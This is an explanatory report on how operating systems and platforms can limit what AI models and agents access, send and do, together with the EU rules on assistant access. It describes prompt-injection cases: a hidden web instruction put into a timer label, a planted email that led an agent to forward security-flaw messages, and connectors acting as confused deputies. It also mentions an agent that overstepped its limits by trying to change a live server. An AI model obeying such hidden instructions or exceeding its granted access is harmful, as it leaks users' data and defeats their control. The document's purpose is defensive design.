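A model's output should have the same access restrictions as all the data used to produce it. For example, a summary of a calendar that only the user may see should also be visible only to the user. Otherwise, an app could remove any restriction by having the model rewrite the protected text.

For recipients, the rule is an intersection. If an output *y* comes from inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ*, then

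recipients(*y*) = recipients(*x*₁) ∩ recipients(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ recipients(*xₙ*)

so a person may receive the output only if they were allowed to receive every input. The same reasoning applies to the other limits. If the user wants a recording deleted after 30 days, its summary should go then too, and if one input must stay on the device, so must the output.

The rule soon becomes too strict. The user, Ana, Ben and Chidi may access the recording, but only the user may access the calendar. If the model reads both to write "We agreed the budget and meet again on 14 May", the rule stops the user from sending that sentence to the people who will be at the meeting. The date is harmless, but the operating system cannot tell from the sentence which other calendar entries influenced it.

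The problem gets worse over a long task because the results of earlier tool calls stay in the model's input. Each new source can therefore add limits, and nothing removes them. After the model has read a recording, a calendar and some notes from another project, the user may be the only person allowed to receive anything it writes.

A developer can avoid some of this by keeping sources apart. Ordinary code can look up the next meeting and add the date after the model writes the summary, so the model never reads the calendar. The user can also lift a limit by reading the finished text and choosing to send it. This is reasonable for a short email, but a person checking a ten-page report could easily miss one sentence from a private source.

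A more technical solution is to track each piece of data separately. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, in which a model that never sees untrusted data writes a small program for the task. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted inputs, and applies rules to each action. The operating system could then trace a date to one calendar entry, but it still could not separate the sources of a paragraph that a model had written after reading all of them.

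The system should also treat a model's output as untrusted if the model has read untrusted content. Apple's *Secure your app*, a talk for developers, gives the example of a seemingly harmless app action that sets a timer. The model can write a label for the timer, so a hidden instruction in a web page could lead it to put another instruction in the label. The model then reads that instruction when the user later asks for a list of timers. If the label had been marked as untrusted, like the web page, the system could handle it more carefully.

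### Matching the question to the risk

A detailed grant does not have to mean a detailed question. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask For Permission*, argued that platforms should choose a way of asking separately for each permission, instead of using the same one for everything. They wanted to save people's attention for access with severe consequences. Their rule is a short series of questions:

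1. Can the user easily undo the action, or would abuse be merely annoying? If either is true, the platform grants access automatically.
2. Does the user normally start the action, or can they change it before it happens? If so, the platform uses a trusted control, such as a system-drawn button, a picker or a screen for reviewing the result.
3. Can the action wait for the user's approval? If so, the platform shows a prompt while the app is running. If not, it asks at installation.

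The operating system should still record access that it grants automatically. If an app changes the wallpaper, for instance, the settings should show which app did it and let the user change it back.

Felt and colleagues applied the rule to 83 smartphone permissions, after asking 3,115 smartphone users which risks they considered minor. They concluded that a platform could grant 55% automatically and handle 23% with trusted controls, while 16% needed run-time prompts and 6% needed a warning at installation. They then examined the 20 most popular free iPhone apps and estimated that these would show an average of 0.25 run-time prompts each. This was a preliminary check by the rule's designers, who did not test the rule on users.

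The rule works fairly well for a system model:

| Request | Deciding point | Way of asking |
|---|---|---|
| A game writes dialogue | Abuse would mostly waste battery | No question, but a record of battery use |
| The note-taking app adds tasks to a list | The user can easily remove them | No question, but an "Undo" button |
| The app summarises a recording | The user starts it | A picker and a system-drawn "Summarise" button |
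| The app emails the summary | The user can change it first | A review screen with the text and recipients |
| The app checks email overnight for urgent messages | It must work while the user is asleep | Permission in advance, with an end date |

The risk of some requests depends on the input, so a platform cannot set a single severity for "summarise" across all apps. Whether a mistake can be undone also depends on what happens to the output. A user can delete a bad summary, but cannot take back one the app has already sent to someone.

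The researchers also warned against offering developers two ways to get the same access. Android had a trusted screen for sending text messages and a permission that let apps send them directly, and developers often chose the permission even when the screen would have worked. If a platform offers both a system-drawn "Summarise" button and open access to the model, many developers will probably choose open access, so the button will protect people only if open access is harder to get.

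### The note-taking app under each design

Suppose someone uses the note-taking app for four weekly meetings. After each one, the app summarises the recording, searches the calendar for the next meeting and emails the summary to the three other attendees. A new colleague joins in the third week. The user has already granted the ordinary microphone and calendar permissions, so the table includes only the extra prompts for AI.

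| Design | Prompts in four weeks | What a malicious version could still do |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 | Analyse every recording and the whole calendar for any purpose, and upload the results |
| Tasks | 2, for summarising and searching | Summarise or search all the same data, and upload the results |
| Sources and recipients | 4, for the recordings, the next month's calendar, the three attendees and the new colleague | Analyse the permitted data for any purpose, and email something false or embarrassing to the attendees |
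| Actions | 4, one for each email | Analyse everything unseen, and upload the results if the platform only checks emails |
| All seven fields, with trusted controls | 1, for the next month's calendar | Write a misleading summary and hope the user sends it |

The seven-field design needs few prompts because the user's ordinary actions provide most of the information it needs. Choosing a recording and pressing "Summarise" sets the function, source and trigger. The new colleague appears on the review screen before the user presses "Send". The user presses eight system-drawn buttons over the four weeks, but would have pressed similar buttons in the app anyway.

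Someone with ten meetings a week would see 40 prompts in four weeks under the action design, but only one under the single switch. This is a reason to include routine emails in a review screen instead of adding a separate "Are you sure?" prompt.

The designs that limit recipients rest on the strong assumption that the operating system controls everything the app sends. Without that control, a malicious version of the app could upload the original recordings without using AI. Even so, the narrower designs would help when an honest app's model follows a hidden instruction. The model could not email an outsider or read last year's calendar if the permission for that task covered neither.

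### Windows agent connectors

Microsoft has begun building parts of such a system for AI agents. An agent connector is software that lets an agent use an app or a system tool, such as File Explorer. Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI to tools and data. Programs that provide tools through MCP are called MCP servers. Windows lists the available connectors in its on-device registry. Microsoft says users and administrators can choose which connectors each agent may use.

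Every call from an agent to a connector in the registry passes through a Windows proxy. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), the proxy checks the caller's identity, applies the permissions and logs the interaction. Developers must sign their connectors and declare the minimum access each one needs. Windows runs a connector under its own account in a separate session, where it cannot reach the user's files, passwords or open windows without permission.

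The permission for files is much less precise. The user grants it to the host, the app they are using, and Microsoft warns that it covers every MCP server the host uses. Suppose the note-taking app uses one connector to save summaries in Documents and another to fetch the weather for outdoor meetings. If the user agrees to share files so that the first connector can save a summary, the weather connector can read them too, and like other contained connectors, it has internet access.

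This can easily create a confused deputy. The weather connector's developer never had to request access to the files, yet a hidden instruction in a weather report might now reach them. The grant specifies a host and a set of files, but it does not limit which connector uses the files, what task they are used for, or who receives the result.

It also covers many files at once. On an agent's settings page, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it, but the choice applies to six folders together: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Someone who wants an agent to sort their music has to share their documents as well. Microsoft says in the same guide that agents' privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". The preview falls well short of this, although the company has promised more detailed controls before general release.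 The folder-level choices that Apple is adding to macOS are closer to that standard.

#### Containers for agents

Microsoft Execution Containers, a newer Windows feature, can be much more specific. They run an agent, or only the code it generates, inside limits that Windows enforces. Developers or administrators list the files and network destinations that the agent may use. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced an early preview in June, and the feature is now generally available, according to *Microsoft Execution Containers*.

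That announcement gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent can read and change the site's code but can only read the live server's settings. If it tries to change the server because that would be the quickest way to finish, Windows stops it. The agent cannot loosen these rules. In the four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, by contrast, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the part that processed incoming text.

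Limiting which network destinations an agent can reach gives users some control over who receives their data, which ordinary app permissions lack. The control is rough, because a container that allows a connection to an email service does not necessarily control whom the agent emails. The developer may also be the one who writes the rules. In that case, the rules protect users from an honest developer's misbehaving agent, but not from a dishonest developer, who could allow a connection to their own server.

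### Confirming actions on Apple and Android systems

Apple and Google have focused on actions, especially when their own assistants operate other companies' apps. In those cases the assistant operates the app, whereas elsewhere an app calls the system model, but the platform must make a similar decision about what the model may do.

On Apple's systems, developers describe their apps' actions to Siri through a framework called App Intents. For common actions, such as deleting photos, Apple provides a standard description called a schema. An app that adopts the schema automatically gets Apple's assessment of the action's risk. Apple considers deleting data, sending data out and changing shared content riskier than most other actions.

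When Siri's model chooses an action, the system combines this assessment with the current circumstances and, if the overall risk is high, asks the user to confirm the action. Setting a timer might not usually need confirmation, but might need it after the model has read something untrusted. This addresses the weakness of a fixed severity scale. However, Apple does not explain how the system weighs the circumstances, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well it works. In *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer says only that Siri "may" confirm actions with side effects.

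A locked phone needs stricter rules, because the person speaking to Siri may not be the phone's owner. Each schema has a default rule about whether the user must unlock the phone first. Developers can make the rule stricter, but an app that weakens it won't build with Apple's tools. Apple's *App Intents updates* also lists ways for developers to make an action undoable and to mark items as shared, so that the system can ask the user before destroying something that other people use.

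These automatic confirmations do not cover an app that runs its own agent on Apple's model, so the developer has to write any confirmation. Apple's framework can run the developer's code before every tool call and block the call if that code reports an error. The note-taking app could use this to show the user the recipients before sending each email. A careless developer might forget this step and a malicious one would leave it out, so the user is better protected when Siri sends the summary than when the app's own agent does.

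In *pre-action policy hook before multi-step App Intent / Siri AI perform()*, a developer asked Apple to go further by adding a check before multi-step actions. The check would receive the action, its details and the identity of the agent requesting it. It would then allow the action, warn the user, ask for confirmation or refuse, and keep a record on the device. The developer argued that one-time permissions do not suit agents that may choose a destructive tool by mistake, repeat a failed step endlessly or move data between apps. This design is close to checking every request against a seven-field grant.

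#### Android

One of Android's two ways for an agent to operate an app is AppFunctions, which Google (2026) announced in February. Developers use it to offer specific functions. An agent needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to find and run them, according to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*. As of May 2026, only trusted testers could use the functions with Google's Gemini assistant.

Gemini can also operate apps as a person would, by tapping through them on a virtual screen, but only apps on Google's list. The user can watch and take over, and InfoQ (2026) reports that sensitive actions such as purchases require confirmation. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes how Gemini stops just before the checkout when it orders food.

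Stopping at the checkout is sensible because the user can see the whole order and its price before a mistake costs money. Privacy has no equally obvious stopping point. An agent that reads a private message to decide what to order may disclose something from it before the checkout, for example in a note to the restaurant.

*Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Google is also testing a settings page that lists the agents on a phone, including those from other companies. The page resembles the record that should accompany automatic access. It could help people find and remove an agent that causes problems, but only after the problems had started.

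### Policies written for a single task

Developers and platforms write most permissions before they know what the user will ask for. Tsai and Bagdasarian, at Google, proposed writing a new policy for each task. In their system, Conseca, a language model reads the user's request and some information the developer considers trustworthy, such as a list of email addresses, then writes rules for the tools the agent may use. Ordinary code enforces the rules, so a hidden instruction in an email cannot override them.

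In one example, Alice asks an agent to reply to urgent emails from work. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email because the task does not require deletion. Each rule comes with a short explanation that a person can check against the rule. The check is useful here because the explanation limits recipients to the list of work users, while the rule accepts any address at the company.

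The researchers tested the system on 20 file and email tasks on a Linux computer, with five trials of each:

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed policy that forbids only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed policy that forbids all changes | 0 | Yes |
| A new policy for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

With the task-specific policies, the agent therefore completed about two fewer tasks than it did without a policy, almost the same loss as with a loose fixed policy. To test security, the researchers planted an email asking the reader to forward messages about security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks in urgent emails. The results are encouraging, but the researchers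 invented the tasks, and this email is the only attack they describe.

#### Policies that depend on earlier steps

A policy written at the start cannot name a recipient that the agent has not found yet. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, lets the rules refer to what the agent has already done and read. If a user asks for a refund to whoever sent them money last week, the agent must first read the list of transactions. It can then pay only a sender on that list, in the right amount. A policy for the note-taking app could similarly require the agent to look up the meeting and then email only its attendees.

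A rule that lets the app send a summary only to people on the guest list would not help if the attacker wrote the invitation and put their own address on the list. The app would follow the rule and still send them the summary. A review screen would give the user a chance to notice the extra address.

Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a simpler policy that only lists the tools each task may use. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent's model, and measured how many attacks each one stopped. On AgentDojo, a set of mostly short tasks, Sapien stopped 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, and the tool list stopped 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, Sapien stopped 65% of 212 attacks and the tool list stopped 32%.

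This is the best evidence here that permissions should cover more than the function. If a task needs the email tool, a list of allowed tools has to permit all email, but a rule about recipients can still block an email to an outsider. However, the researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at tools that the tasks needed, where a simple list is weakest. More than a third of those attacks were still possible under Sapien.

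Agents with Sapien's extra protection completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy. Some failures came from rules that were too literal. One policy required a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury".

### Objections and replies

Narrower permissions could lead to so many prompts that people stop reading them. Microsoft says its goal is for users to approve "all queries for user data as well as actions taken", which could mean dozens of decisions when someone asks an agent to help them prepare for the day ahead.

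A platform can check seven fields without asking the user seven questions. Trusted controls can fill in most of the fields, and sensible defaults, such as processing on the device, can fill in others. Sapien goes further and sends its refusals to the agent instead of the user, so that the agent can try another approach. That works when the agent has made a mistake, but if the policy is wrong, the agent may give up on something the user wanted. Software that decides for users blocks some actions they want and allows some they don't. Open-ended requests will still need some permission prompts, which a platform should save for new recipients and for actions that the user cannot undo.

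A more serious problem is that an app can use a general-purpose model to do other tasks under a permitted label. An app with permission only to summarise could give the model a calendar and tell it to summarise only signs of illness. The platform would still classify this as a request to summarise. Tools can be equally general. In the Toolathlon tests, the researchers had to ban a tool that ran any Python program, because permission to use it would have allowed almost anything.

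*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that a developer can write a policy in advance for an ordinary app with a fixed purpose, but nobody knows the least access an agent needs until the user gives it a task. Each follow-up request may change what access the agent needs.

A platform should therefore not rely on the function field alone or treat "summarise" as a safe category of access. Limits on sources and recipients hold however the developer words the request. If the model can read only one recording, no instruction will make it reveal a year of hospital appointments. Task labels are still useful for honest apps and for making a button understandable, and a fixed output format can make misuse harder.

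Vague requests are harder because, as Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge, they lead to broad policies that may permit harmful actions. For "prepare me for Thursday", the platform could let the agent read widely but send nothing. This would interrupt people less than asking about each new source, and most preparation does not involve sending anything.

Developers may also object to the extra work. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes a system in which developers or language models write policies in advance for each app and for each purpose a user is likely to have. A small company whose app has 30 functions, each with several purposes, could have to write, test and update a hundred or more policies.

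Platforms can do much of this work. Apple's schemas assign risk without effort from the developer, though an app with an unusual action may have no suitable schema. Tsai and Bagdasarian needed less than a day to add the email tool and part of the file system to their prototype. Their system writes the policies, but developers still have to decide which information is trustworthy, and a wrong decision could let an attacker influence the policies.

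Developers also have an incentive to ask for broad access, since it avoids errors and support requests. Apple's rule for locked phones is a good model. The platform sets a minimum level of protection that applies by default, and developers can make it stricter but not weaker.

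## Can a platform limit access fairly when it competes with the apps?

Setting a minimum level of protection gives a platform's owner power over other companies' apps, and the owner usually has apps of its own. Google decides that the note-taking app can use Android's built-in model only while the app is on the screen. If Google's own recorder could summarise meetings overnight, people might prefer it even if its summaries were no better.

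The conflict of interest matters most for assistants, because an assistant becomes more useful with every app it can read or operate. Bruegel (2026), an economic think tank, warns that the market for AI services could tip, meaning that one company gets far enough ahead to take nearly all of it. The owner of an operating system could make this more likely by keeping the best access for its own assistant.

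It is hard to tell why a platform owner sets a rule, because the same rule can protect users and hold back a rival. Apple argues that, unlike app developers, it has an incentive to protect people's privacy and security. This is plausible, since customers are likely to blame Apple if an iPhone leaks their messages. But Apple also gains if other assistants are less useful than Siri.

### Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act

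The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), passed in 2022, sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other companies depend on to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to give other companies free access to the same operating system features that their own services use. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists iOS, Android and Windows among the systems subject to these rules, but not macOS. A company that breaks the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

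As an exception, the article allows a gatekeeper to take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop this access from compromising the integrity of its system, if it can justify them.

The Commission, which enforces the law, at first interpreted "integrity" narrowly. In March 2025 it decided how Apple must let other companies' watches and headphones work with iPhones. According to *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), a legal commentary, the Commission reasoned that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications and rejected them. It also said that Apple could not refuse access just because it distrusted another company, since outsiders cannot verify that judgement.

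That narrow interpretation suits headphones better than AI assistants because it leaves out harm to the user's privacy. If a hidden instruction leads an assistant to forward someone's private messages, the operating system may still be working perfectly.

### The decision on Android

In January 2026 the Commission began to specify what Article 6(7) of the DMA requires of Google when other companies' AI services run on Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have. It published draft measures in April and a binding decision on 16 July. This kind of procedure does not assess whether a company has complied and cannot lead to a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google's Integration of Gemini* (2026) nevertheless describes the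 draft as a ruling that Google had violated the DMA.

The decision covers 11 features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Many of them let an assistant respond to a spoken wake word, see what is on the screen or operate other apps. Three concern models directly:

- Other AI services must get the same access to Google's on-device models, including Gemini Nano, as Google's own services, for example in performance.
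- Other companies must be able to run their own models under the same hardware conditions as Google's, and share them with other apps.
- Other companies' apps must be able to work in the background under the same rules as Google's apps.

These requirements could affect Android's rule that only the app on the screen can use the built-in model. If Google's own services can use it in the background, Google will probably have to let other AI services do the same or justify the difference. Google might be able to keep the rule if its own services follow it too.

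Google must provide access to the features, including on phones from other manufacturers, without extra settings or inconvenience for the user. The deadline for most of the features is 1 August 2027.

#### Apple's objections to the draft

The draft measures applied only to Android, but Apple (2026) opposed them in a long response to the Commission. It argued that attackers would want to use prompt injection to exploit an assistant's access to the microphone, the screen and other apps. The draft relied mainly on users' consent to prevent such attacks. Apple wrote that a consent screen does not stop a malicious app from recording a conversation and "merely shifts the blame to the user who clicked" the button.

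Apple cited a survey of 205 people by Wu and colleagues (2025) on permissions for AI agents. In it, 90% of participants granted more access than a task needed, and 78% shared data that an agent wrongly claimed to need. These results fit the earlier evidence on phone permissions and are a good reason not to rely on consent alone. But they apply to the platform's own assistant too, since a person who misunderstands a request from a rival assistant may also misunderstand one from Siri or Gemini.

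Apple also complained that Google would have no way to stop bad actors, such as developers of apps that undress people in photos, from using its on-device models.

#### What the Commission changed

The final decision goes some way towards meeting these objections. Google may set conditions of privacy, security and integrity for five of the most sensitive features:

- operating other apps through a virtual screen
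- using the functions that apps offer to assistants
- changing system settings
- searching the data that apps store on the phone
- making suggestions based on what the user is doing

Google and independent certifiers will check whether an assistant qualifies, and must decide within four weeks of an application. Google has to publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May. For everything else, the Commission relies on users' consent, existing privacy and cybersecurity law, and Google's right to protect Android's integrity.

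The five features do not include access to Gemini Nano, so Apple's complaint about bad actors is only partly resolved. Google might struggle to argue that a fake nude image damages the integrity of Android. A content filter would be easier to defend than a ban on certain developers, because Google could apply it to every request, including its own.

The Wolters Kluwer commentary makes the opposite criticism, that the Commission gave Google too much control. An assistant may have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", a standard that is hard for a regulator to check. Google can also suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm, and Google appoints the body that hears appeals.

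A platform might also grant access only to assistants with "advanced reasoning capabilities". This is difficult to defend as a safety rule, because a simple assistant that can only set timers and read out calendar entries could fail to qualify, even though it might be much safer than one that can plan a long task.

The power to suspend is easier to justify. The tests of app stores showed that developers can change an app's behaviour after approval, so a certificate may be unreliable within a few months. But Google could also use this power to remove a competitor at short notice. A clearer standard of evidence and an appeal body that Google did not choose would reduce that danger.

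#### Google's appeal

On 28 September 2026, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and Digital Policy Alert lists the case as under appeal. Google argues that the decision would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for European users, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Such an appeal does not suspend the decision unless the court orders a suspension, so Google still has to prepare for the 2027 deadlines.

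### The dispute over Siri AI

Apple has kept its new assistant, Siri AI, off iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) says regulators would require the company to give any AI system almost unlimited access to a user's device, including the ability to read messages and make purchases.

Apple had proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, and Apple's response to the Android draft describes a similar design. Suppose someone asks another company's assistant to send a meeting summary to Ana. The assistant would pass the request to an agent inside Apple's operating system. That agent would find the summary, limit what the assistant could see, check the action and, if necessary, ask the user to confirm it. The assistant might never need to read the address book.

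This resembles the design in which the operating system checks every request against a detailed grant, and it should limit the damage from prompt injection. But it would make every other assistant depend on Apple's software. If Apple's agent misunderstood a request or refused it too readily, the user might blame the other assistant and go back to Siri.

Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU straight away and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Apple had asked for an exemption instead of finding a solution that complied with the law. The Commission also told Neowin that the DMA does not stop Apple from launching Siri AI, but requires it to give other companies equivalent features.

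Both accounts could be true. Apple proposed a solution, and the Commission may have judged that it came too late to count as equal access. Eighteen months is long enough for people to get used to one assistant, so the delay would have given Siri an advantage. But a rushed system for letting assistants control a phone could cause harm that is hard to undo.

Apple still planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on the Mac. Mac apps from other companies, including AI agents such as Meta's Muse, can already read messages or control other apps if the user allows it. This makes it harder to argue that such access is always too dangerous, although Apple has since tightened its rules on the Mac as well.

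Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, spoke by phone on 30 June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a friendly tone, but the call did not end the dispute. In mid-August, *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) found that the two sides were still giving conflicting explanations for the delay.

### Apple's limits on its server model

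Apple's conditions for Private Cloud Compute, which exclude developers with a very popular app, have also drawn complaints. Gruber quotes the developer Gui Rambo, whose app ChibiStudio has been downloaded more than 2 million times in over ten years on the App Store. Rambo makes little money from it. Apple counts first-time downloads over an app's whole life, so one popular old app excludes all of a developer's apps, including new ones with few users.

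When Apple announced the conditions in June 2026, it offered no paid option for developers who exceeded the limits. Gruber took this as a sign that Apple was worried about having enough servers for Siri AI alone. His guess fits the rule better than a concern about safety would, since the limits apply regardless of what an app does.

The limits probably do little to hold back Apple's largest competitors, because OpenAI and Google have their own server models and do not need Apple's. Mid-sized developers lose most, because they are too successful for free access but too small to run a large model themselves. They can pay to use another company's model, but competitors below the limit then have lower costs.

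Running out of servers is a legitimate reason to restrict access. Apple could deal with it more fairly by charging larger developers or giving each app a quota. Either would let Rambo use the model without allowing one popular app to overwhelm the servers.

### Objections to Chrome's Prompt API

Chrome's Prompt API raises a different concern, because Google wants as many websites as possible to use it. Critics worry that websites will come to depend on Google's model.

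A developer who tests prompts only in Chrome will adjust them until Gemini Nano gives good answers. The same prompts may work badly with another browser's model, and users may blame that browser. At a 2025 meeting of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, one reviewer said the API was meant to use browsers' market share to spread models. Another replied that the design did not require this, since a browser could use whatever model was already on the device.

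Google pointed out several errors in the group's published review, including quotations that did not appear in the document it reviewed. The group apologised and reopened the matter. But Google did not deny that different models would give different answers.

Google sought approval in April 2026 to launch the API for websites, although Mozilla had already registered its opposition (discussion begun by Bogadi, 2026, *Intent to Ship*). Alex Russell, drawing on the experience of Microsoft's Edge team, then objected that websites could not choose or even identify a version of the model. An update might therefore break a site that relied on it. Russell wanted Google to return the API to a trial stage.

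Reilly Grant replied for the Chrome team that "the browser picks the model" because sharing one saves users downloads and storage. Grant was also reluctant to reveal the model's version, because developers might write their sites for particular models instead of checking what the browser could do. Other Google engineers said that Edge would offer the same API with a different model, and that Google was willing to change its own model if sites became too dependent on its quirks.

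Whether the API favours Google depends on how well real websites work in other browsers. Grant accepted this and said the true test would be whether sites work in both Chrome and Edge. Websites can also avoid the API by using a cloud model or supplying their own, so Google's control is weaker on the web than on Android.

Google's policy on prohibited uses, which it asks developers to acknowledge, may be harder to justify. If Microsoft and other browser makers each added their own policy, a small website might have to follow several sets of rules to use what looks like one function. A browser maker has good reason to forbid abuse of its model, but a common policy would be easier to follow and would give no single company control over what websites may do.

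### How to tell a protective gate from an exclusionary one

Four tests can help judge whether a limit on access is fair. They are whether the platform's owner is subject to the same rule, whether it has published its criteria, whether it has identified a risk that the rule reduces, and whether developers can appeal. Parts of these tests appear in the DMA and the Commission's decisions, but combining them to judge access to built-in models is an inference, not an established legal standard.

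| Gate | Same rule for the owner | Published criteria | Stated risk | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification for five Android features | Unclear until Google publishes its conditions | Due by 1 May 2027 | Harm to privacy, security or integrity | To a body that Google appoints |
| Apple's plan for other assistants | No, since Siri AI would launch first | None in its announcement | Stolen data and unwanted actions | None in its announcement |
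| Apple's limits on its server model | No, since Siri AI has no such limit | Yes | None | None in the published conditions |

The first test gives the owner a reason to avoid needless restrictions. If Google's recorder also had to stop summarising when the user switched apps, Google would soon see how much that annoys users. The test should compare what users can do rather than compare apps, because an owner can avoid its own rules by building a feature into the operating system. For example, Apple's new warnings about Full Disk Access would be unfair to other assistants if Siri could read the same messages after a single tap.

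This test has limits. Apple objects that a platform's owner is not just another developer, because it is responsible for the whole system. The owner may reasonably trust code that it wrote and can update. That justifies inspecting other companies' code more closely, but it doesn't justify giving the owner's assistant extra features.

Published criteria are most useful when outsiders can measure compliance with them. The Commission's 2025 decision on Apple specified speeds for Wi-Fi connections, while the draft for Android set no comparable figures for wake words, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None*. Google could replace "adequately hardened" with a requirement that assistants resist a specified percentage of prompt-injection attacks in a test. It would have to keep some of the attacks secret so that developers could not prepare only for the ones they knew.

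If a platform owner states the risk behind a rule, others can check whether the rule fits that risk. Prompt injection, for example, is a much better reason to limit sending messages than to limit which button opens an assistant. Because an owner can always name some risk, it should also have to explain why a milder rule would not be enough.

A slow appeal does little good, because a small company whose assistant loses access for six months may have no users left by the time it wins. If there is strong evidence of immediate harm, the platform should be able to suspend the assistant right away, but someone independent should review the case within days.
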